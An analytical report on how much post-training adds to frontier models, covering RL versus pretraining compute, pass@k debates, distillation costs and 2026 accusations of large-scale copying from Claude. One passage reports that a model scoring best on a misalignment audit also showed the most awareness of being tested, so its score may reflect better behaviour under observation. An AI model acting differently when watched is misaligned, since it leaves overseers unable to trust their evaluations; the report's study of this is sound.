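- Chess differs from language. It needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and a program can check every answer exactly. Pretraining loss also fell much faster with extra data than it does for text, which changes the best split.
- The law counts FLOP. At the utilization rates used earlier, 28 per cent of FLOP is 49 per cent of dollars. A developer trying to get the most from a fixed number of dollars would therefore choose a different split.
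- The result depends on the measure of success. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL added little for the larger ones, and more pretraining was often the better choice.

The team also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text. Lower pretraining loss again went with better results after RL, and more pretraining tokens went with faster improvement. This supports the form of the law, but the team tested only one model size, so the experiment provides little evidence about the best split for language models. Analysts can use the finding that the best RL share grew with the budget, but they should not put the percentages themselves into an estimate for a frontier model.

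### Ord's arguments that RL is inefficient

The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful about RL. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he compares how much information a model can receive in each stage. In pretraining, each token is one of roughly 100,000 possibilities, so it provides at most about 16 bits of information, or about 11 after allowing for how common each token is. In RL, a score of right or wrong provides at most one bit, however long the rollout.

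By the earlier count, pretraining takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token and RL takes 10. If a rollout is 10,000 tokens long, pretraining offers up to roughly 270,000 times as much information per FLOP as RL. The ratio is smaller late in pretraining, when the model can already predict much of the text. If only one bit per token is left to learn, the ratio is about 17,000. It grows with longer tasks, because an agent that writes a million tokens before it gets a score receives a hundredth as much information per FLOP as one that writes 10,000.

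However, bits of information aren't equally useful. Most of what a model learns from the next token concerns wording and facts that have no bearing on a given task, while a reward concerns what the developer wants the model to do. DeepSeek used RL to turn its base model into a strong reasoning model, with less than 4 per cent as much compute as pretraining took. That would be very hard to explain if a bit from RL were no more useful than a bit from pretraining. Developers can also use rewards with many levels, such as rubric scores, and train later models directly on successful rollouts.

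RL's share may not fall even if Ord is right that RL is inefficient. If developers badly want skills they can't get from pretraining, they will have to spend more on RL because it is inefficient, and its share will rise. The share falls only if they decide the skills aren't worth the price or find a cheaper way to get them.

Ord also argues that much of the measured gain from reasoning models comes from reasoning for longer when they answer. He observes that scores often climb from about 20 to 80 per cent when a model uses 100 times as much compute to answer, and estimates that RL compute has to grow about 10,000-fold for a similar climb. On this view, RL mainly teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, and customers pay for that reasoning every time they use the model.

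Benchmark results are partly consistent with this. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of coding tasks on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on it may not have sped up because the models had little room to use extra compute. Epoch suggests a different reason, that developers hadn't aimed recent RL at tasks of this kind.

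Epoch AI replies to the cost argument that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. If long reasoning makes an answer 100 times as expensive and prices fall tenfold a year, the answer returns to its original cost after two years. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* makes a related case. A commenter there suggests checking whether the cost of running AI models doubles faster than the length of software tasks they can complete, which the non-profit METR measures. *METR Time Horizons* reports that task length doubled about every three and a half months among models from 2025, compared with METR's older estimate of seven months. By the commenter's test, progress is becoming less affordable only if running costs double even faster than that.

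Cheaper inference also lowers the cost of a given amount of RL, because rollouts are a form of inference, and it makes the resulting model more attractive to customers. RL's share of cost would fall if developers kept the savings, but could rise if they spent them on more rollouts.

### Pretraining is improving quickly again

For most of 2025, developers with more money to spend had good reason to put it into RL, because pretraining seemed to be yielding little. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this had changed at the company.

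He reports log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. Lower values are better. OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token.

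*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the OpenAI data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate.

There is some doubt about the size of the change. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the bend in the curve may have come from the way OpenAI measured loss, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Broader measures of capability haven't shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers tentatively attribute this gap to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. If they are right, lower loss is an unreliable guide to what a finished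 model can do.

It is also unclear whether the fast rate will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of research at once and used computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. On this account, much of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up. Pachocki, by contrast, writes that many more fundamental advances in pretraining are conceivable as soon as 2027.

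### Cheaper pretraining or more of it

A fall in loss can go with a higher or a lower post-training share. It depends on whether the developer found a cheaper way to pretrain or simply spent more. Suppose pretraining and post-training each cost 100 to begin with:

| What changes | Pretraining | Post-training | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| A better method halves the cost of reaching the same loss, and the developer keeps the saving | 50 | 100 | 67% |
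| The developer uses the better method but spends as much as before, and gets a lower loss | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The developer gets a lower loss by spending three times as much | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| The same, and the better base persuades the developer to double its RL | 300 | 200 | 40% |

OpenAI's chart doesn't show which of these happened, because it plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would mostly answer the question.

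A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI did more than enlarge its training runs. Assuming loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of compute, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much compute. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. More compute could explain the whole improvement only if OpenAI had previously been using a small part of its compute for pretraining, which is possible on gw's account. Better methods probably account for some of the fall. A different mix of training text might too, since a model trained on more code would be better at predicting OpenAI's code without more compute.

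Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that pretraining now takes less compute to reach a given result. Kaplan published a curve showing that Anthropic's loss has fallen over time, and most of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP in total.

Pretraining is again a serious alternative to RL as a use of money, so OpenAI's post-training share is probably lower than it would have been if pretraining had remained stalled. The share may still be higher than in 2025, because a better base model makes RL more productive, as the chess experiments showed.

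Post-training has not run out of gains either. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch's capabilities index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent), so roughly half of the progress came from something other than lower loss. That half includes gains from longer reasoning and distillation as well as RL, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models.

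Policy could also move the share. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. If developers adopted such limits, the post-training share would probably rise even if the returns to RL were poor. Anthropic has pointed out that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of RL, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They say it is unclear how much further post-training can go without better bases.

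### What to watch

For a laboratory that pretrains its own models, the share will most likely change slowly from here. If RL is already near parity with pretraining, the share has little room left to rise in GPU-hours or dollars. Both stages also still seem to benefit from more spending. This judgment relies on indirect evidence, since no large laboratory has published comparable costs for both stages over several generations of models.

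The following would be signs that the share is rising:

- A developer reports RL and pretraining compute for two successive models, in the same unit, and RL has grown faster.
- Pass rates are still climbing steeply at the end of long RL runs, or developers keep finding new kinds of work where RL brings large gains.
- Developers reach the same pretraining loss with far fewer FLOP and don't use the saving to train larger base models.
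- Laboratories accept a limit on pretraining loss but none on RL.

If the share were levelling off, RL and pretraining budgets would grow at about the same rate over two or more generations, and developers would describe improvements in the base model as a reason to scale up both. In experiments, moving a fixed budget from one stage to the other would make little difference to the finished model.

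Signs of a falling share would include these:

- Developers disclose much larger pretraining runs while their RL compute stays about the same.
- RL gains flatten early even on new tasks and with better base models.
- Better rollout software cuts the cost of RL, and developers don't use the saving to run more of it.
- Developers get skills that once needed RL by training on existing rollouts during mid-training, and the analyst counts that stage with the base model.

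## Measuring what post-training adds to a base model

The cost of post-training is a poor guide to how much it improved a model, because the same spending improves the model much more near the start of an RL run than near the end. An analyst therefore has to measure capability separately.

The cleanest test compares models with the same pretraining but different post-training, using the same tasks and tools. Any difference in score then comes from post-training, including the longer reasoning it teaches a model to do when answering.

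A finished model is hard to compare with its raw base because base models follow instructions badly. A tester usually has to put worked examples in the prompt, and a low score may only mean that the model answered in the wrong form. Comparing two finished models avoids this problem, but it shows only what the later model's post-training added beyond the earlier one's. The full gain over the raw base is probably larger.

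Outsiders rarely know whether two closed models share a base. The closest substitute for comparing models with the same base is to compare models with nearly equal pretraining loss, which measures the base model before any RL.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Alongside Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan published capability scores for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. 机器之心 reports these figures from the charts:

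| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the October 2024 update of 3.5) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while loss fell by only 0.002. Lorica attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base than o3 but scored 12 points lower. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates the least a model can do but not the most.

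GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. Even if the better base accounts for that whole gain, a 0.002 difference in loss would be worth less than one of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. On these figures, more post-training on a base of about the same quality added roughly twice as many points as a much better base did without training for long reasoning.

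The index is Anthropic's version of the one in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Both versions use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its standard form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that a model can get an index score without taking every test, because these values are fitted to all the known results together.

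Epoch's best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so 22 points is about 19 months of progress at the frontier. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. Anthropic uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a page in the same set of notes.

Epoch AI's public scores provide a partial check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)* (2025) gives the later model 139 when it can use up to 64,000 reasoning tokens. This 9-point gain is close to Anthropic's 10.5. Epoch's range for GPT-4o runs from about 124 to 131, so the 2.9-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 could easily be noise, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large to be noise.

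The comparisons are most reliable between models from the same company. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, which probably favours Claude. Each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a loss of 0.279 for Claude and 0.904 for GPT-4o doesn't mean Claude had the better base model.

Base models with equal loss also aren't necessarily equally useful. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that developers could make loss look worse without weakening the model after RL, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Kaplan was arguing against using loss alone to limit AI development, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasize cases where a model improves but its loss doesn't show it. Still, the o3 example relies on losses that OpenAI published while arguing for such a limit.

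### Whether OpenAI's models shared one base

Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had used the GPT-4o base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If they are right, o3's 22-point gain is a gain over a model with the same base, and OpenAI got more than a year of flagship models from one pretraining run.

The evidence for a shared base is strongest for o1, whose loss is identical to GPT-4o's. For o3, the LessWrong post *What is o3's base model?* notes that the smaller o3-mini has the same knowledge cutoff as GPT-4o and o1, late 2023. This suggests a shared base, but a developer can train two bases on data with the same cutoff. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* lists GPT-4.1 as a separate base, but notes that OpenAI keeps secret how its models are related. The 0.002 difference in loss is consistent with either a new base or further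 training of the old one.

The claim is harder to check for GPT-5 because similar losses don't establish that two models share a base. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, very close to GPT-4o's 0.904, but the two use different tokenizers and so can't have come from the same pretraining run. The nearly flat loss that Mowshowitz noted between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is what one would expect if OpenAI kept reusing a base, but it isn't enough to show that OpenAI did so.

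An analyst can treat the shared base as very likely for o1, likely for o3 and unconfirmed for GPT-5. The capability comparison doesn't depend much on whether the models share a base, because bases with almost the same loss are a reasonable match even if they came from different training runs.

### Success in one attempt and in many

Index scores don't show whether RL gave a model new abilities or made it use old ones more reliably. Researchers study this by letting a model try each problem many times. Pass@1 is the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

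pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If a model gets two out of ten attempts right, its estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 per cent.

A base model can solve fewer problems than its RL-trained version when each gets one attempt per problem, but more when each gets many. In an invented test of 100 problems, the base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the RL-trained version has a 90 per cent chance on 60 of the problems and no chance on the other 40.

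| Attempts per problem | Base model | Model after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

The model after RL is far more useful to someone who wants one good answer, but it can solve fewer problems. In the opposite case, RL raises the chance of solving some problems from zero to 5 per cent, and the base model could not catch up on those problems with any number of attempts.

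### Whether RL creates ability

The dispute took its present form in April 2025, when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared base models with versions trained by RL on tasks with checkable answers, a method often called RLVR. For mathematics, the researchers applied RL directly to the pretrained model, without SFT, so that RL was the only difference. For coding and visual reasoning, they used models that had already learned to follow instructions.

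On several mathematics benchmarks, the RL models scored higher when k was small, but the base models matched and then passed them once k reached the tens or hundreds. The researchers concluded that RL mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already find. Raschka similarly holds that post-training gives a model access to knowledge it gained in pretraining.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a reply published in June 2025, argues that RL encourages correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Pass@k can hide this improvement because it gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The problem gets worse as k grows. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition, for instance, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the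 right one within 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time.

Other experiments from 2025 also had mixed results. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* cites Yuan and colleagues, who found that RL combined skills from pretraining into new ones, and Sun and colleagues, who saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains part of the disagreement. During ordinary RL, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. This happened both on mathematics problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. The model also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. Pass@256 can therefore stay flat or fall even as the model becomes able to solve new problems.

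Some of the apparent gains may be luck. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77 per cent of the time, so a base model that failed every attempt may still have had a small chance of solving it. But the team also restricted RL updates to the hardest group of problems, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks then rose above the base model's, which chance in choosing the problems can't explain.

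*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a simplified model to explain the losses, which it predicts will occur mostly on problems the base model solves only occasionally. RL samples a limited number of rollouts, so training can settle on a common wrong approach before a rare correct one appears. On this account, the losses come from a flaw in current training methods, and better methods could prevent them without teaching the model anything new.

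In the chess experiments described earlier, the researchers could look more closely at what RL changed because they could check every move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly increased the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred after SFT. On hard puzzles, it made correct moves that had been almost absent more likely, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. This helps explain why RL did little to improve the larger models' pass@16.

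*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests which changes to a base model's behaviour reproduce the gain from RL on hard competition problems. It traces the gain to a few decisions that the base model would not make, which suggests that most of the reasoning still comes from pretraining.

Newer work also supports the view that RL makes existing ability reliable. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of the small model OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They also planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, so RL doesn't seem to have improved how the model represents mistakes internally.

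Bangera and Gupta take the high starting pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge before RL. That is reasonable for most of these problems, but the result comes from one small model on an easy test, where RL had little new to add. Pass@256 also rose during training, whereas in the 2025 experiments RL models fell behind their base models at large k.

The two positions differ less than they seem to when a task has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the task 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time. RL that only makes each step more reliable can therefore let a model do work that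 it almost never finished before.

Cursor has the most relevant evidence from a commercial model. During RL for Composer 2, both average performance and the best result out of K attempts improved on held-out coding tasks. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths. But with a small K, both measures would also rise if RL only made existing solutions more likely, since the base models in the 2025 experiments needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models. Cursor also has an interest in showing that its training added something to Kimi K2.5.

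The evidence makes it very likely that much of RL's gain on short mathematics problems comes from greater reliability, and that some hard problems and long tasks become solvable in practice only after RL. How much each effect contributes in the largest RL runs is still unknown, because the academic experiments used far less compute.

### What this means for someone with only a base model

If RL mainly makes existing ability reliable, a person with only the base model can recover part of that reliability by generating many attempts. This works best when a program can pick out a correct one, as when code has to pass a known set of tests. In the invented example above, nine attempts with a perfect checker would bring the base model level with the RL model, but would take about nine times as much computing per problem.

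Without a checker, making many attempts helps much less. A common substitute is to choose the most frequent answer. If the base model gives the right answer 10 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, that method will nearly always pick the wrong one.

Repeated attempts are also useless when a failure has consequences. An agent that sends messages, changes a live database or tries to break into a network can't discard its first 50 failures. For this kind of work, pass@1 is the measure that matters, and a reliable checkpoint is worth much more than a base model with a high pass@k.

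Whoever holds the base model can also reward its hidden successes in a new RL run, which will work faster if those successes appear more often. If the model almost never succeeds, its holder first needs easier tasks, expert examples or the outputs of a stronger model.

If RL creates ability, sampling from the base model won't recover it, and whoever holds the base model has to repeat the training or copy its results. Even if RL only draws out ability the base model already has, the same is nearly true for long tasks. At a success rate of 0.6 per cent, the base model needs about 117 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and each attempt may take hours.

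### How much RL depends on the base model

Post-training also works better on a stronger base model. Cursor tested this before training Composer 2, using a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It made three versions of the model with increasing amounts of continued pretraining, each amount a fixed multiple of the one before. Each version then went through the same short SFT stage and the same RL run. The lower a version's loss before RL, the higher its reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

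This is a direct test, because only the continued pretraining varied. But it has just three points, from one model in one field, and Cursor measured loss on code as well. A fixed number of steps also can't show whether the better base would reach a higher ceiling or only reach the same one sooner. The chess experiments suggest that more pretraining raises both the starting level and the rate of improvement.

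Anthropic's figures include a comparison of this kind for frontier models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through post-training in the same batch. Fable 5.2 had the somewhat better base, with a loss of 0.237 against 0.243, and scored 2 points higher on Anthropic's index (179.4 against 177.4). An internal model from August 2026 had different post-training and almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, at 0.238, but scored 3.6 points lower, at 175.8. The difference in post-training therefore went with a larger gap in scores than the difference in bases did, though both gaps are small enough for noise to matter.

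A better base may reduce misaligned behaviour as well as improve capability. 机器之心 reports that the batch also included Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and that Anthropic ran an automated audit of misaligned behaviour on all four models. Scores, where lower is better, fell as the bases became stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku to 3.10 for Sonnet, 2.79 for Opus and 2.67 for Fable. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so its low score may partly reflect better behaviour under observation.

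No single number describes what post-training adds, because the gain depends on the base model. Suppose an old base scores 130 with light post-training and 140 with heavy RL, while a new base scores 135 and 150. Heavy RL adds 10 points to the old base and 15 to the new one, and switching to the new base adds 5 points with light post-training and 10 with heavy RL. The strongest model scores 20 points more than the weakest, so crediting 15 points to post-training and 10 to the base counts 5 points twice. An estimate of the gain from post-training should therefore specify the base model, the earlier post-training it starts from, and the number of attempts allowed.

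## Finding the cheapest way to rebuild post-training

A developer's post-training costs include failed experiments, tasks that taught the model nothing, and other work to find out what works. Someone who follows a few months later can avoid much of this spending. The follower already knows that the result is possible, often knows roughly how the developer got it, and can learn from finished models. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

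A follower can train on a stronger model's outputs, download an open-weight model that someone else has already post-trained, or run RL itself. Epoch AI guesses that a developer who uses frontier models' outputs needs several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If the saving is three- to sevenfold and applies to RL as much as to the rest of training, the $281 million RL run in the earlier worked example would cost a follower about $40 million to $94 million. A follower who wants only one narrow skill, or only what open models can already do, may pay thousands of dollars or nothing for training.

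### Distillation

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) answers many prompts, and another model (the student) learns to predict those answers token by token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes this as training on synthetic data. Distillation originally meant only training the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can still do that, but a company's paid service usually returns little more than text.

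Distillation is much cheaper than RL for the same amount of text. The student learns from every token, while a long RL attempt may produce only a single score. Distillation also needs no environment or grader, and it uses chips about as efficiently as pretraining does. However, the student sees only the teacher's path through a task, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes and has little chance of becoming better than the teacher.

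The best-known early results came from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs in January 2025. Epoch AI gives their scores on AIME, on MATH (another set of competition problems) and on GPQA (graduate-level science questions):

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
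| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student reached 91 per cent of R1's AIME score and 87 per cent of its GPQA score. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that text once takes about 7.7e20 FLOP, or 860 GPU-hours at a utilization of 0.25, and costs about $1,700. Buying the tokens at Grok 4's price of $15 per million would add $60,000. By comparison, the 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero would cost about $200,000. DeepSeek also tried RL directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, but the result scored only 47 per cent on AIME, according to its R1 paper.

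Very small sets of examples also worked surprisingly well. A team led from Stanford built a model called s1, also in early 2025, by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the model scored up to 57 per cent on AIME. The examples probably drew out ability that the Qwen model already had, so a follower can't expect to teach a model new skills as cheaply.

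The savings also depend heavily on the benchmark. Epoch AI found that distillation from R1 raised GPQA scores as much as a several-fold increase in pretraining compute would, but raised MATH scores as much as an increase of hundreds of times or more. Its estimate of a several-fold saving is based on broader sets of benchmarks, and Epoch describes the evidence as patchy.

Long tasks with tools are a harder test. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose full reasoning customers can't see, to teach two smaller Qwen models. The students learned from Luna's actions, either alone or with the short summaries of its reasoning that OpenAI provides. The paper used two benchmarks, AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified. AppWorld's tasks are errands in everyday applications, grouped into scenarios that an agent passes only by completing every task. In SWE-bench Verified,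 the agent has to fix reported problems in real software.

| Model | AppWorld tasks | AppWorld scenarios | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (the teacher) | 89.3% | 82.1% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-32B before distillation | 11.5% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-32B trained on actions | 44.4% | 19.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B trained on actions and summaries | 59.1% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, as released | 60.7% | 32.1% | 69.3% |

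With the summaries, the student closed 61 per cent of the gap to its teacher on single AppWorld tasks, but only 39 per cent on whole scenarios and 36 per cent on software tasks. The training data was cheap. To collect it, the team ran Luna 270 times for AppWorld and 4,000 times for software, and kept the 2,970 software runs that succeeded. If each software run took 100,000 tokens, all 4,000 would cost $6,000 at Grok 4's price.

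A larger student trained on more data might recover much more than these two did. Both were small and started out weak, and the larger one ran out of its token budget in more than a third of its software runs. But the last row of the table weakens the case for distilling at this scale, because a newer open model of similar size did about as well on AppWorld and twice as well on software without any of this work.

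Distillation seems to be a starting point for post-training a commercial model. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, developers use a stronger model's outputs mainly in SFT and mid-training, often with about a million prompts, to get a model started on reasoning or a new field. They then have to generate and filter more data and run a lot of RL. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and teams building open datasets have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger ones. Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to because RL now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

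### What companies reported about large-scale copying in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, against its terms of service, to improve their own models. The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are far larger:

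| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

An exchange isn't the same as a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their own customers' requests by passing them to Claude. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. An agent task also takes many exchanges. Luna needed about 17 for a software task, and at that rate Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about 9 million tasks.

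The outputs would still be cheap next to a frontier RL run. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, which would cost $1.5 million at Grok 4's price. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges in Anthropic's February statement, so each would have averaged about 7,700 tokens. At that length, Alibaba's exchanges would come to 1.2 trillion tokens and cost about $17 million, or less if many of those tokens were input to Claude rather than output.

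How much the accused companies gained is much less clear. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can significantly improve reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than these, but it gave no scores. It also has a commercial interest in stopping the practice.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further. They call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and say it greatly shortens their timelines and cuts their costs. The advisory includes no comparison of models trained with and without distillation, and some of its details are doubtful. It lists Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but Grok 4 came out six months after R1, so it could only have helped with later versions. The agencies also claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert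 thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on that model.

At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

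None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic later also accused SenseTime, saying it had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

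Independent researchers have doubts too. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), several say the claims about Kimi K3 lack evidence, and some point to its technical innovations. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that frontier outputs are an efficient way to start a model reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese laboratories' progress. SCSP, an American think tank worried about distillation, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody outside the companies has verified the counts, and that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of copying from that of good engineering.

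Large-scale copying therefore probably took place and probably helped. But the evidence doesn't support any particular figure for how much of a Chinese model's ability came from it.

### Open-weight models that are already post-trained

Anyone who downloads a finished open-weight model gets its pretraining and post-training for free, and the strongest of these models are now very capable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model announced in July 2026, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks chosen by Moonshot, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

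If each parameter takes half a byte, Kimi K3 fills 1.4 terabytes, and holding it in memory takes at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per GPU-hour, those GPUs cost $36 an hour, though a follower would also have to pay to run a stolen model.

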